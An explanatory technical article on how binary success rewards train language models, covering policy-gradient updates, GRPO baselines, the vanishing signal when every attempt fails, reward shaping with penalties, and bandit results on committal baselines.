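# Reward shaping and missing negative gradients in reinforcement learning of language models with sparse rewards

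## How a success reward trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour, receives a numerical score for it, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of language models use it for tasks where a computer program can check the result, such as mathematics, programming or looking up facts. The simplest score is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This score is clear and easy to compute, but on a hard question almost every output earns a 0, and under some training methods a 0 does not change the model. Trainers can respond with updates that make failed outputs less likely (*negative gradients*) or by changing the score itself (*reward shaping*), but either response can push training in an unwanted direction.

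### One question and its score

An example question is "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, adding one to each exponent and multiplying the results gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the text ends. One complete output is an *attempt*, which papers often call a "rollout" or "trajectory". The same prompt can produce different attempts. A *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the outputs it may produce for a prompt. In the online tutorial *REINFORCE*, Wolfe explains that we can treat each token as a separate action of the policy or the whole output as one action, and that the whole-output view fits well when the only score arrives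 at the end.

The score comes from a *verifier*, a program that checks the result. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few graphics processors, gives unit tests and exact-match checks as typical verifiers. For the divisor question, the verifier would find the final number in the attempt and compare it with 24. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, which makes this a *binary success reward*. An attempt that factorises 360 correctly but multiplies the exponents without adding one to each, and so answers 6, gets the same 0 as an attempt that ignores the question.

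A reward is *sparse* when it comes only at the end of an attempt and is seldom positive. Sparsity depends on the model as much as on the task. A strong model finds 24 nearly every time, while a weak one may need hundreds of attempts.

### The update

After the verifier has scored an attempt, the training program changes the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, by

Δθ = η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

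Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt, y for the attempt and π(y | x) for the probability the policy gives that attempt. This is the policy-gradient update. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats the field's main algorithms as variations on it.

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which small parameter changes would raise the probability of this attempt fastest. The probability of an attempt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm is convenient because it turns that product into a sum over tokens.

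The middle factor, the *advantage*, is a single number. It is the reward r minus a *baseline* b, and some methods rescale the result. A positive advantage moves the parameters along the direction, which makes the attempt more likely, and a negative advantage moves them the opposite way. The remaining factor, η, is the step size, a small positive constant. The correct answer does not appear in the formula. The update can only make the model's own attempts more or less likely, so it never directly raises the probability of a solution that is not among them.

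Subtracting a baseline b from the reward lets failures change the model as well as successes. If the policy solves the divisor question a quarter of the time and b = 0, a success has an advantage of 1 and a failure has an advantage of 0, so only successes change the model. With b = 0.25, a success has an advantage of 0.75 and a failure has −0.25, so both do. Averaged over infinitely many attempts, the two choices give the same update. The baseline adds the same multiple of each attempt's log-probability gradient, and these gradients average to zero because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

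The baseline b changes the noise. Lambert points out that noise is worse under sparse rewards, where scores are 0 or 1 rather than closely clustered. Real training uses only a handful of attempts per question, so the choice of b determines whether a particular failure changes the model at all.

### Where the probability goes

It helps to shrink the problem to one choice among a few options. The model gives each option i a raw score z_i, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

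π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose the software draws option j and the advantage is A. The logit of option i then changes by

Δz_i = η × A × (1[i = j] − π_i)

where 1[i = j] equals 1 for the drawn option and 0 for every other. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives this rule in general, and Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive it for the tokens of a language model. If A is positive, the logit of j rises and all the others fall. If A is negative, the logit of j falls and all the others rise. If A is zero, nothing moves. The changes always add up to zero, so an update can only shift weight between options.

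The table shows this update for three options with initial probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The step size is 1, far larger than anyone would use in training, to make the changes visible. Each cell gives the new probability, with the change in the logit in brackets.

| Option | Before | Option 1 drawn, A = +1 | Option 1 drawn, A = −1 | Option 3 drawn, A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.741 (+0.4) | 0.438 (−0.4) | 0.710 (+0.6) |
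| 2 | 0.300 | 0.184 (−0.3) | 0.441 (+0.3) | 0.263 (+0.3) |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.075 (−0.1) | 0.120 (+0.1) | 0.026 (−0.9) |

In the right-hand column, the update penalises an option that was already rare. The logit of option 2 goes up, but its probability drops from 0.30 to 0.26 because the logit of option 1 goes up by more. A negative advantage raises the logits of the other actions but not always their probabilities, contrary to what Yao and colleagues write. A smaller step would not prevent this drop in the example. If option 2 were the correct answer, penalising a wrong option would have made the correct one less likely.

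Li notes that the factor (1 − π_j) gives a drawn option with probability 0.1 nine times the push on its own logit that it gives one with probability 0.9, for the same advantage. Rare correct answers therefore catch up quickly when they are drawn, but they seldom are. Yao and colleagues show that the *expected* change in an option's logit is proportional to its current probability, so the logit of a correct answer with a probability of one in ten thousand hardly moves on average, however large the answer's advantage.

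The description above treats each logit as if an update could change it separately. In a real model, the same parameters produce the logits for every prompt and position, so an update on one attempt also affects others, in ways that depend on the network.

### Three sources of the baseline

REINFORCE, the oldest of the standard algorithms, dates from 1992. In its simplest form it has no baseline, so the advantage is just the reward. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the update makes successful attempts more likely, and failed attempts contribute no gradient. Many versions use a running average of past rewards as a baseline, which they subtract from each reward.

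Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns its baseline by training a value network alongside the policy. This network predicts the remaining reward from the text so far. If it predicts 0.25 and the attempt then fails, the advantage is about −0.25. Because the prediction changes from token to token, different parts of one attempt can receive different advantages. PPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the policy. Once a token's probability has shifted beyond a set ratio in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to the update.

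The value network is expensive, since it is usually about as large as the policy itself. It can also be hard to train when only the last token of an output carries a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, gave both reasons for dropping it and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO draws a *group* of attempts for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i is

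A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in the attempt receives this same value.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the divisor question and two of them reach 24. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every step in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so a lucky guess in a correct attempt gets +1.73, and a correct factorisation of 360 gets −0.58 if the attempt went on to answer 6.

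The example also shows how comparison with the group turns a reward of zero into a negative gradient if another attempt did better. *RePO* (2025) notes that when all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a group in which every attempt failed.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts per question, but Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shrinking the Variance* that even industrial training is often limited to 16 or fewer, because generating text takes a lot of compute. A mean over so few attempts is a rough estimate of the policy's true success rate. If the true rate is one in four, a group of eight should contain two successes on average, but it will quite often contain one or four.

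Some researchers also disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues omit this step, citing evidence that it biases the objective without improving results. In the example, omitting it gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. Lambert sees a possible drawback to omitting it. When only one attempt in eight succeeds, the division raises that attempt's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.65, and a model may have the most to learn from questions with a single success.

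### Success rate and variety

Another measure worth tracking besides average reward is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. It can be much higher for large k than for small k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

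*Entropy* measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Its formula is −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the table above, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.73 after the update that rewards option 1. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses entropy as a proxy for the variety of reasoning paths that a model can sample. When entropy falls too far, the attempts in a group become similar, and if they all contain the same mistake, the model has little chance of finding the correct answer.

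### Attempts that contain tool calls

An attempt can include text that the model did not write. While answering the divisor question, the model may write a short program that counts the divisors of 360. The surrounding software runs the program and inserts the output, 24, into the text, and the model continues from there. If the model writes a search query instead, the software inserts the retrieved documents. One attempt may contain many such calls.

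With a binary success reward, the verifier still checks only the final answer. It neither rewards a well-written program nor penalizes a pointless one, unless the trainers add a separate reward term for calls. The update rule does not change. Lambert's derivation splits the log-probability of an attempt into terms for the model's output and terms for the environment's responses. The response terms do not depend on the model's parameters, so their gradient is zero. The update therefore trains the tokens that make up the call like any others the model wrote, but not the inserted output. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) uses GRPO in this way to train function calling, in which a model requests an operation from outside software in a fixed format.

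The credit a call receives can therefore be quite wrong in any single case. Suppose one of the two correct attempts in the group of eight used the program and the other did the sum by hand. The tokens of the call get +1.73, although the attempt without it did just as well. Suppose also that a failed attempt ran the same program, received 24, and then miscopied it as 42. The call in that attempt gets −0.58, although it was the only part that worked. Over many groups these errors tend to average out, and the model becomes more likely to call the program where attempts with a call succeed more often than attempts without one. Where both succeed equally often, a binary success reward does not consistently favor either, and how often the model calls the program can drift.

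## What happens when every attempt fails

A failed attempt can leave a model unchanged for two reasons, depending on the baseline. Without a baseline, failures never contribute to the update. Li and Ng (2025) calculate how noisy this makes training in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, a paper on why reasoning models state falsehoods. By their formula, if the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the standard deviation of the update is about ten times its average.

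When the baseline is the group's mean reward, a failed attempt gets a negative advantage only if another attempt in the group succeeded. If k of G attempts are correct, GRPO gives each wrong one an advantage of −√(k / (G − k)). In a group of eight, that is −2.65 when seven attempts are correct, −1 when four are, −0.58 when two are and −0.38 when only one is. The penalty for each failure therefore shrinks as the question gets harder, and it is zero when no attempt is correct. (The standard deviation is then also zero, so training programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.) In PPO, a failure also has an advantage of about 0 once the value network has learned to predict 0 for the question.

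### How often a group is unanimous

Suppose the attempts at a question are independent and each succeeds with probability p. All G of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The group is therefore unanimous, and produces no update under GRPO, with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

On hard questions, nearly all of this comes from the second term, the probability that every attempt in a group fails, which equals 1 − pass@G. The table gives it for three group sizes.

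| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 10.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |

When each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 attempts takes eight times as much sampling compute and still leaves more than half of the groups without a success. If p = 0, every attempt fails regardless of group size.

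The formula applies to one question at a time, and using a model's average accuracy across questions underestimates the share of unanimous groups. If a model never solves one question and always solves another, its average success rate is 0.5. The formula then predicts that 0.8% of groups of eight are unanimous, when in fact all of them are. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. Because p^G + (1 − p)^G is a convex function of p, its average over many questions is never below its value at the average p. The gap tends to be larger when the questions vary more in difficulty.

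They also measured the gap for Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The model's average accuracy of 0.325 predicts that 56% of groups of two attempts should be unanimous, while their question-by-question calculation gives 90%. They put 57.5% of the questions at a success rate of 0 and 22.5% at a rate of 1. For these figures to be consistent, the remaining 20% must have success rates at or very near one half, which suggests that each estimate rests on just two attempts. If so, 80% of the groups were actually unanimous, and many of the questions counted as impossible were ones the model had failed only twice. Even 80% is far above the 56% predicted from the average.

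Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make a firmer estimate from a larger dataset, Big-Math, which gives Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts on each of 215,608 mathematics problems. They calculate that 59% of groups would be unanimous, with all attempts succeeding or all failing, at four attempts per group, 44% at eight and 17% at 64. When they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were unanimous. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on all 64 on 7.2%. The calculation treats the success rates on these problems as exactly 0 and 1, so it somewhat overstates how many groups would stay unanimous however large they were.

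### Disagreement sets the scale of the update

Groups that are not unanimous also differ in how much they move the model. Write s for the gradient of an attempt's log-probability, s̄₊ for its mean over the correct attempts in a group and s̄₋ for its mean over the wrong ones. The mean reward is μ = k/G. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Averaging advantage times gradient over the group gives

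g = (1/G) × [k × (1 − μ)/σ × s̄₊ − (G − k) × μ/σ × s̄₋]

Since k/G = μ and (G − k)/G = 1 − μ, both terms contain the factor μ(1 − μ)/σ, which is equal to σ. The update is therefore

g = σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The update moves the model from its wrong attempts towards its correct ones, and the size of the move is proportional to σ. In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 with four correct attempts, 0.43 with two, 0.33 with one and 0 with none. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scales the update by σ² instead, which falls faster, from 0.25 to 0.19, 0.11 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore keeps more of the signal on hard questions, but there is still no signal when every attempt in the group fails.

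Bay and Yearick describe σ as "exactly the size of the training update", which is a little too strong because the update's length also depends on the length of s̄₊ − s̄₋, and that varies from group to group. The identity also applies only to the first update on a fresh batch, before PPO-style clipping has any effect, and it leaves out any term that keeps the model close to a reference copy.

According to an earlier, more general result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small. This happens whether the average reward is near the best or the worst possible, and it also holds for PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve this because it rescales the update for a whole batch, so prompts with little reward variation still contribute almost nothing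 compared with the others.

### How fast the signal fades

Training methods differ in how much an occasional success on a hard question is worth. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that, with binary rewards, several popular methods amount to gradient ascent on some increasing function h(p) of the success rate, averaged over the questions:

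- REINFORCE without a baseline maximises p itself.
- GRPO maximises approximately 2 arcsin √p.
- Rejection sampling maximises approximately log p. It discards the wrong attempts, trains on the average of the correct ones, and skips the question if there are none.

To compare them, suppose that a single logit z decides between a correct and a wrong answer, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so by the chain rule the expected push on z is h′(p) × p(1 − p). The table gives the result for very large groups. Its last column gives the result for groups of eight, calculated with Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups.

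| Method | Expected push | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.01, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.50 | 0.0995 | 0.026 |
| Rejection sampling | 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.077 |

At p = 0.01 with very large groups, GRPO's average update is ten times as large as REINFORCE's, and rejection sampling's is a hundred times as large. With eight attempts, these factors shrink to about 2.6 and 7.7. None of the three methods makes any update in the 92% of groups where every attempt fails, so they differ only when at least one attempt succeeds. One success in eight moves z by about 0.12 under REINFORCE, 0.33 under GRPO and 0.99 under rejection sampling, each multiplied by the step size.

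Davis and Recht also describe a version of rejection sampling that continues until it has a fixed number of correct answers. This version maximises log p exactly, but at p = 0.01 it needs 100 attempts on average for each success, and at p = 0 it never stops.

Rejection sampling never uses a negative gradient, yet it has the strongest signal of the three methods on hard questions, so a missing negative gradient is not enough to explain weak learning there. The more basic problem is a shortage of correct attempts. With a group-mean baseline, training cannot make failed attempts less likely unless at least one attempt in the group is correct.

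The choice of h also determines which questions count most. Raising a success rate from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.01 to the REINFORCE objective and about 0.02 to the GRPO and rejection sampling objectives. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.01 under REINFORCE, 0.08 under GRPO and 0.69 under rejection sampling.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. If the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, all of them have the same maximum, and they compare the choice to one between two standard loss functions in classification. They allow that the choice may affect the course of training, and it did in a simulation by Bay and Yearick, who gave each of 6,000 questions its own adjustable logit and trained for 150 steps with groups of eight. The hardest quarter of the questions reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 without the division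 by the standard deviation. Some of this gap may simply reflect faster training, because the division makes every update at least twice as large for a given step size. The simulated questions also shared no parameters, whereas in a language model progress on one question can help or hurt another.

### A confident wrong answer

In the extreme case, a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 1. Li and Ng point out that this policy is a *stationary point* under a binary success reward, because every attempt earns 0 and the gradient is therefore exactly zero.

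They call this a "spurious local optimum", a term that usually means a policy better than all the policies near it. Their own proof concedes the opposite. An expected reward of 0 is the lowest possible, so any small shift towards a correct answer would improve it, and the policy is strictly a minimum. Training can still get stuck there because the surrounding region is almost flat. (The next section takes up whether a penalty for wrong answers removes the stationary point.)

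A softmax with finite logits never gives any option a probability of exactly 1, so a real model can only come close to this state. If the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts contains a correct one. In the one-logit model above, the expected push under REINFORCE is also about one millionth. Gradient ascent can in principle move the model out of such a state, but not within any realistic training budget.

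Li and Ng offer this argument as one of three reasons why reinforcement learning on final answers might make models hallucinate (confidently state falsehoods) more often. As evidence, they compare twelve released models and find higher hallucination rates in those trained for long reasoning. But several of these reasoning models had only learned to imitate another model's outputs, without reinforcement learning of their own, so the comparison cannot show that any model had become stuck at a stationary point.

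### What the base model can already do

The outcome therefore depends on the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning begins. Davis and Recht write that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the policy gradient will lead to progress.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a search puzzle. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches leave a central node, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. With three branches of three nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and it learned the task with all four reinforcement learning methods they tried. With ten branches of ten nodes each, its success rate started at zero and stayed there with all four methods,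 including three chosen because they address sparse rewards. The model eventually learned to solve the larger puzzle when Prakash and Buvanesh changed the mix of training questions.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove this dependence for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only a final linear layer. They assume that every question has exactly one correct response and that some setting of the layer ranks each correct token above the alternatives by a fixed margin. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a policy-gradient method can train the model to give it reliably, using a number of reward checks that grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. A question at α = 0.01 therefore needs about ten times as many reward checks as one at α = 0.1.

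The *Likelihood Quantile* describes the base model's performance over a whole set of questions. For an error target of 5%, it is the probability of a correct response that separates the worst 5% of questions from the rest. The number of checks again grows with the inverse of this probability, which is 100 if the probability is 0.01. If the base model does no better than random guessing at that boundary, the number can grow as k^N, where k is the number of possible tokens and N is the length of the response. With 32 possible tokens and responses 128 tokens long, that is about 10^193.

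They call this the *base model barrier* and prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with access only to the base model and a reward for the finished response can do much better. With a check after every token, the model can find one correct token at a time, and the worst case grows with N × k, which is 4,096 for the same sizes.

Their synthetic experiment used these sizes and 32 clusters of prompts. For four of them, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^(−12). After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 attempts each, rewarding the finished response had not raised this probability for any of the four clusters, while giving rewards after every token had raised the average across the four.

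It is less clear how far the theorem applies to real models. A worst-case bound shows that some tasks are this hard, but mathematics problems may not be, since they can have many correct solutions and share skills with easier problems. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems, making 64 attempts at each. The trained model had a higher Likelihood Quantile over most of the range, but both models scored zero on the hardest problems. That is consistent with a barrier, but 64 failed attempts cannot establish that a success rate is zero, since a model with a rate of 0.001 would fail all 64 attempts 94% of the time.

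### What a stall looks like in the logs

The clearest sign of a stall is a reward that never changes. Verma describes a run on a task that the base model could not do at all, where the average reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The loss, the quantity the optimiser minimises, can be less informative. If it contains only the policy-gradient term, it is exactly zero when all attempts within each group receive the same reward. Many runs add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which can keep the loss changing while the model learns nothing from the task.

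Training can stall even when the average reward is above zero. In some of Prakash and Buvanesh's runs, half of the questions were large puzzles and half were easier puzzles with either fewer or shorter branches. The average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model had learned to solve only the easier half, using strategies that were useless on the large puzzles, such as exploring just two branches before answering.

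Verma recommends logging the share of unanimous groups, split into all-failed and all-correct. The combined share is ambiguous because it also rises when training goes well. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it climbed towards 100% as the model mastered the questions. If most unanimous groups are all-correct, the model has solved those questions and needs harder ones, whereas mostly all-failed groups mean the questions are still too hard. In one training run by Nie and colleagues, 69% of groups were unanimous, with about 55% of all groups all-failed and 14.5% all-correct.

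A model can keep learning even when every attempt fails in a large share of groups. Verma nearly stopped a run with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss, but the model was learning steadily from the other 30%. A single all-failed group is even weaker evidence that learning has stopped, since a model with a 31% success rate on a question will fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate of 1% at the same 5% threshold, a trainer would need about 300 consecutive failures on that question from an unchanged model.

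## Why rewards with the same best policy can train differently

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no baseline, failed attempts don't change the model. Scoring failures −1 instead makes them change the model too. The best policy stays the same, and the average update may also stay the same, but over many updates this difference can affect which policy training produces.

### The same optimum and the same average gradient

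Write {a, c} for a reward of a for a correct attempt and c for a wrong one, where a is larger. If every attempt is either right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

a × p + c × (1 − p) = c + (a − c) × p

The expected reward is p under {1, 0}, p − 1 under {0, −1} and 2p − 1 under {1, −1}. All three increase with p, so they rank any two policies the same way and share an *optimal policy*, the policy with the highest expected reward. This also holds for an average over many questions, because each reward scheme shifts and scales p by the same amounts on every question. It can fail if an attempt can have a third outcome, such as the model declining to answer.

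For the gradient, add a constant d to every reward:

E[(r + d) × ∇ log π] = E[r × ∇ log π] + d × E[∇ log π]

The last term is zero because π × ∇ log π = ∇π, so E[∇ log π] is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. This is also why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The rewards {0, −1} are {1, 0} minus 1, so both have the same expected gradient. The rewards {1, −1} are {1, 0} doubled, minus 1, so their expected gradient is twice as large.

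The proof requires that d not depend on the attempt and that the attempts come from the current policy. Zeng and colleagues prove a version in which each attempt in a group has its own baseline, provided that the baseline is independent of that attempt. The group's mean reward doesn't meet this condition because it includes the attempt's own reward. Subtracting it gives exactly (1 − 1/G) times the result of subtracting the mean reward of the other attempts, so in groups of eight the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks only to 7/8 of its size.

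### A question with three possible answers

Suppose a model gives the correct answer A with probability 0.1 and the wrong answers B and C with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. The softmax rule from the first section gives the change in each logit after one draw. For a small step, the probability of A then changes by

Δπ_A ≈ π_A × (Δz_A − Σ_k π_k Δz_k)

A gains probability if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. In units of the step size η, the possible updates are:

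- Rewarding A with +1 changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.9, −0.6 and −0.3. The weighted average is −0.36, so A gains 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.36) = 0.126.
- Penalising B with −1 changes them by +0.1, −0.4 and +0.3. The weighted average is −0.14, so A gains 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.14) = 0.024.
- Penalising C with −1 changes them by +0.1, +0.6 and −0.7. The weighted average is +0.16, so A loses 0.1 × (0.16 − 0.1) = 0.006.

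| Answer | Probability | Change in A under {1, 0} | Under {0, −1} | Under {1, −1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.1 | +0.126 | 0 | +0.126 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | +0.024 | +0.024 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Average | | +0.0126 | +0.0126 | +0.0252 |

Under {1, 0}, the average increase in A's probability comes entirely from the 10% of attempts that are correct. Under {0, −1}, it comes from the 90% that are wrong: 0.6 × 0.024 − 0.3 × 0.006 = 0.0126. A batch of eight attempts contains no correct answer 43% of the time. Such a batch produces no update under {1, 0}, but under {0, −1} it still raises A's probability by an average of 0.014 per attempt.

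Penalising one wrong answer mostly raises the probability of the other. When the update penalises B, B's probability falls by 0.156, while C's rises by 0.132 and A's by only 0.024. When it penalises C, B gains 0.264, which is more than C loses, because A also loses probability.

### When the correct answer is rare or absent

In this example, penalties make A's progress steadier as well as more frequent. The standard deviation of the change in A's probability is 3.0 times its average under {1, 0}, compared with 1.1 times under {0, −1}. But this advantage disappears when the correct answer is rarer. The table compares the original example with one where A's probability is 0.001 and B is still twice as likely as C. The last three columns give the standard deviation for a single attempt, divided by the average rise under the same reward.

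| Probability of A | Average rise under {1, 0} or {0, −1} | Relative noise, {1, 0} | Relative noise, {0, −1} | Relative noise, {1, −1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000016 | 32 | 101 | 53 |

When A's probability is 0.001, penalising B raises it by about 0.0001 and penalising C lowers it by about 0.0002. These changes nearly cancel on average, so A's average gain is about a hundredth of the size of a typical change. If there were only one wrong answer, every penalty would raise A's probability, but a language model can usually get a mathematics problem wrong in many ways.

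If the probability of A is exactly zero, every attempt earns the same reward. The expected gradient is then that reward times E[∇ log π], which is zero whether the reward is 0, −1 or any other constant. Individual penalties still move probability between B and C, but they cancel on average. With B at 2/3 and C at 1/3, a penalty on B lowers its logit by 1/3, while a penalty on C raises B's logit by 2/3 but happens half as often. The penalty therefore adds only noise, which might by chance move the model to a policy that sometimes succeeds.

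A penalty also does not remove the stationary point that Li and Ng describe, where a model always gives the same wrong answer. The factor (1 − π_j) is zero at that point, so penalising the answer has no effect. Near it, a penalty changes the timing of progress more than the amount. If only one wrong answer is possible and the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, {1, 0} rewards raise the correct answer's logit by almost 1 once in a million attempts, whereas {0, −1} rewards raise it by about a millionth on nearly every attempt.

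### How a baseline can trap a policy

The comparison so far concerns a single update. Over many updates, each draw changes the policy that produces the next draw, so two methods with the same average update can end up with different policies. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this in *bandits*, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of a few options, called arms, and receives a reward.

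A low baseline is called *committal* because it makes the reward minus the baseline, r − b, positive for most actions, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, good or bad. A high baseline is called *non-committal* because it makes r − b negative for most actions, so the agent becomes more likely to try other actions.

In their simplest case, the better arm gives a reward of 1 and the worse arm gives 0. A single parameter θ sets the probability of drawing the better arm, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The agent learns by *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. With step size α and baseline b, drawing the better arm changes θ by α(1 − b)/p, and drawing the worse arm changes it by αb/(1 − p). The expected change is α(1 − b) + αb = α, whatever the baseline. The table gives the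 individual changes at p = 0.01.

| Baseline | Same as paying | Change in θ from the better arm (1 draw in 100) | Change in θ from the worse arm (99 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | {2, 1} | +200α | −1.01α |
| 0 | {1, 0} | +100α | 0 |
| 0.5 | {0.5, −0.5} | +50α | +0.51α |
| 1 | {0, −1} | 0 | +1.01α |

With b = −1, nearly every draw makes the better arm less likely, and the average update depends on a rare, very large correction that may never happen. Chung and colleagues prove that for any fixed baseline below 0 and any fixed step size, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse arm forever. Each draw of the worse arm lowers θ by at least α|b|, so p shrinks exponentially during an unbroken run of them. The probability of ever drawing the better arm again is therefore below 1, even with infinitely many draws.

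For example, take b = −1, α = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities for the two arms. If the agent keeps drawing the worse arm, p falls from 0.50 to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.09. Multiplying the probabilities of drawing the worse arm at every step gives about a 24% chance that the agent never tries the better one. Chung and colleagues simulated 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse arm.

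Any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 prevents this, because every draw then raises θ by at least α × min(b, 1 − b). The {1, −1} reward without a baseline also prevents it, since it is equivalent to the 0.5 row with every change doubled. The edge cases {1, 0} and {0, −1} also reach the better arm in this problem because no draw lowers θ, although with {1, 0} the first success may take a long time. The trap in the theorem therefore requires a positive advantage for failures. A trainer could create one by giving a bonus to wrong attempts, for instance for correct formatting, without subtracting a baseline.

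Researchers usually subtract a baseline to reduce noise. *Differentiable Bandit Exploration* (Boutilier, Hsu et al., 2020) measured a reduction in variance of several orders of magnitude in a two-armed problem. But the baseline also affects which arm the policy settles on, and variance does not explain this effect. Chung and colleagues compared baselines an equal distance above and below the one with the least variance. Both give equally noisy gradients, yet the lower baseline can lead to the wrong arm when the higher one does not. In a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, even the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a worse arm. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives the best arm a positive advantage and all others a negative one, and the policy reaches the best arm with probability 1 despite the greater variance.

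### How far the bandit results carry over

The proof of the trap assumes natural gradient, a fixed negative baseline and a fixed step size. With the ordinary gradient, drawing the worse arm lowers θ by only α|b|p, so θ falls more slowly as the better arm becomes less likely. Chung and colleagues prove that, with two arms, the ordinary gradient converges to the better one for any bounded baseline. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary stochastic gradient algorithm for bandits reaches a best policy with probability 1 at any constant step size. But convergence can take very long, and in practice Chung and colleagues still saw runs stay near a bad policy when the baseline was negative.

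Natural gradient also prevents A from losing probability when C is penalised in the three-answer example. It lowers only C's logit, so A and B both gain in proportion to their probabilities. The ordinary gradient raises B's logit faster than A's, and A's probability falls by 0.006. The guarantee for the three-armed bandit relies on the best arm gaining probability at every step, so it does not transfer directly to language models, whose training normally uses the ordinary gradient with an optimiser such as Adam.

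*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up to this work, shows that natural gradient with the policy's current expected reward as the baseline converges to the best policy with probability 1, given suitable step sizes. The variance of the update is unbounded with or without the baseline. The baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, so the policy keeps trying every action.

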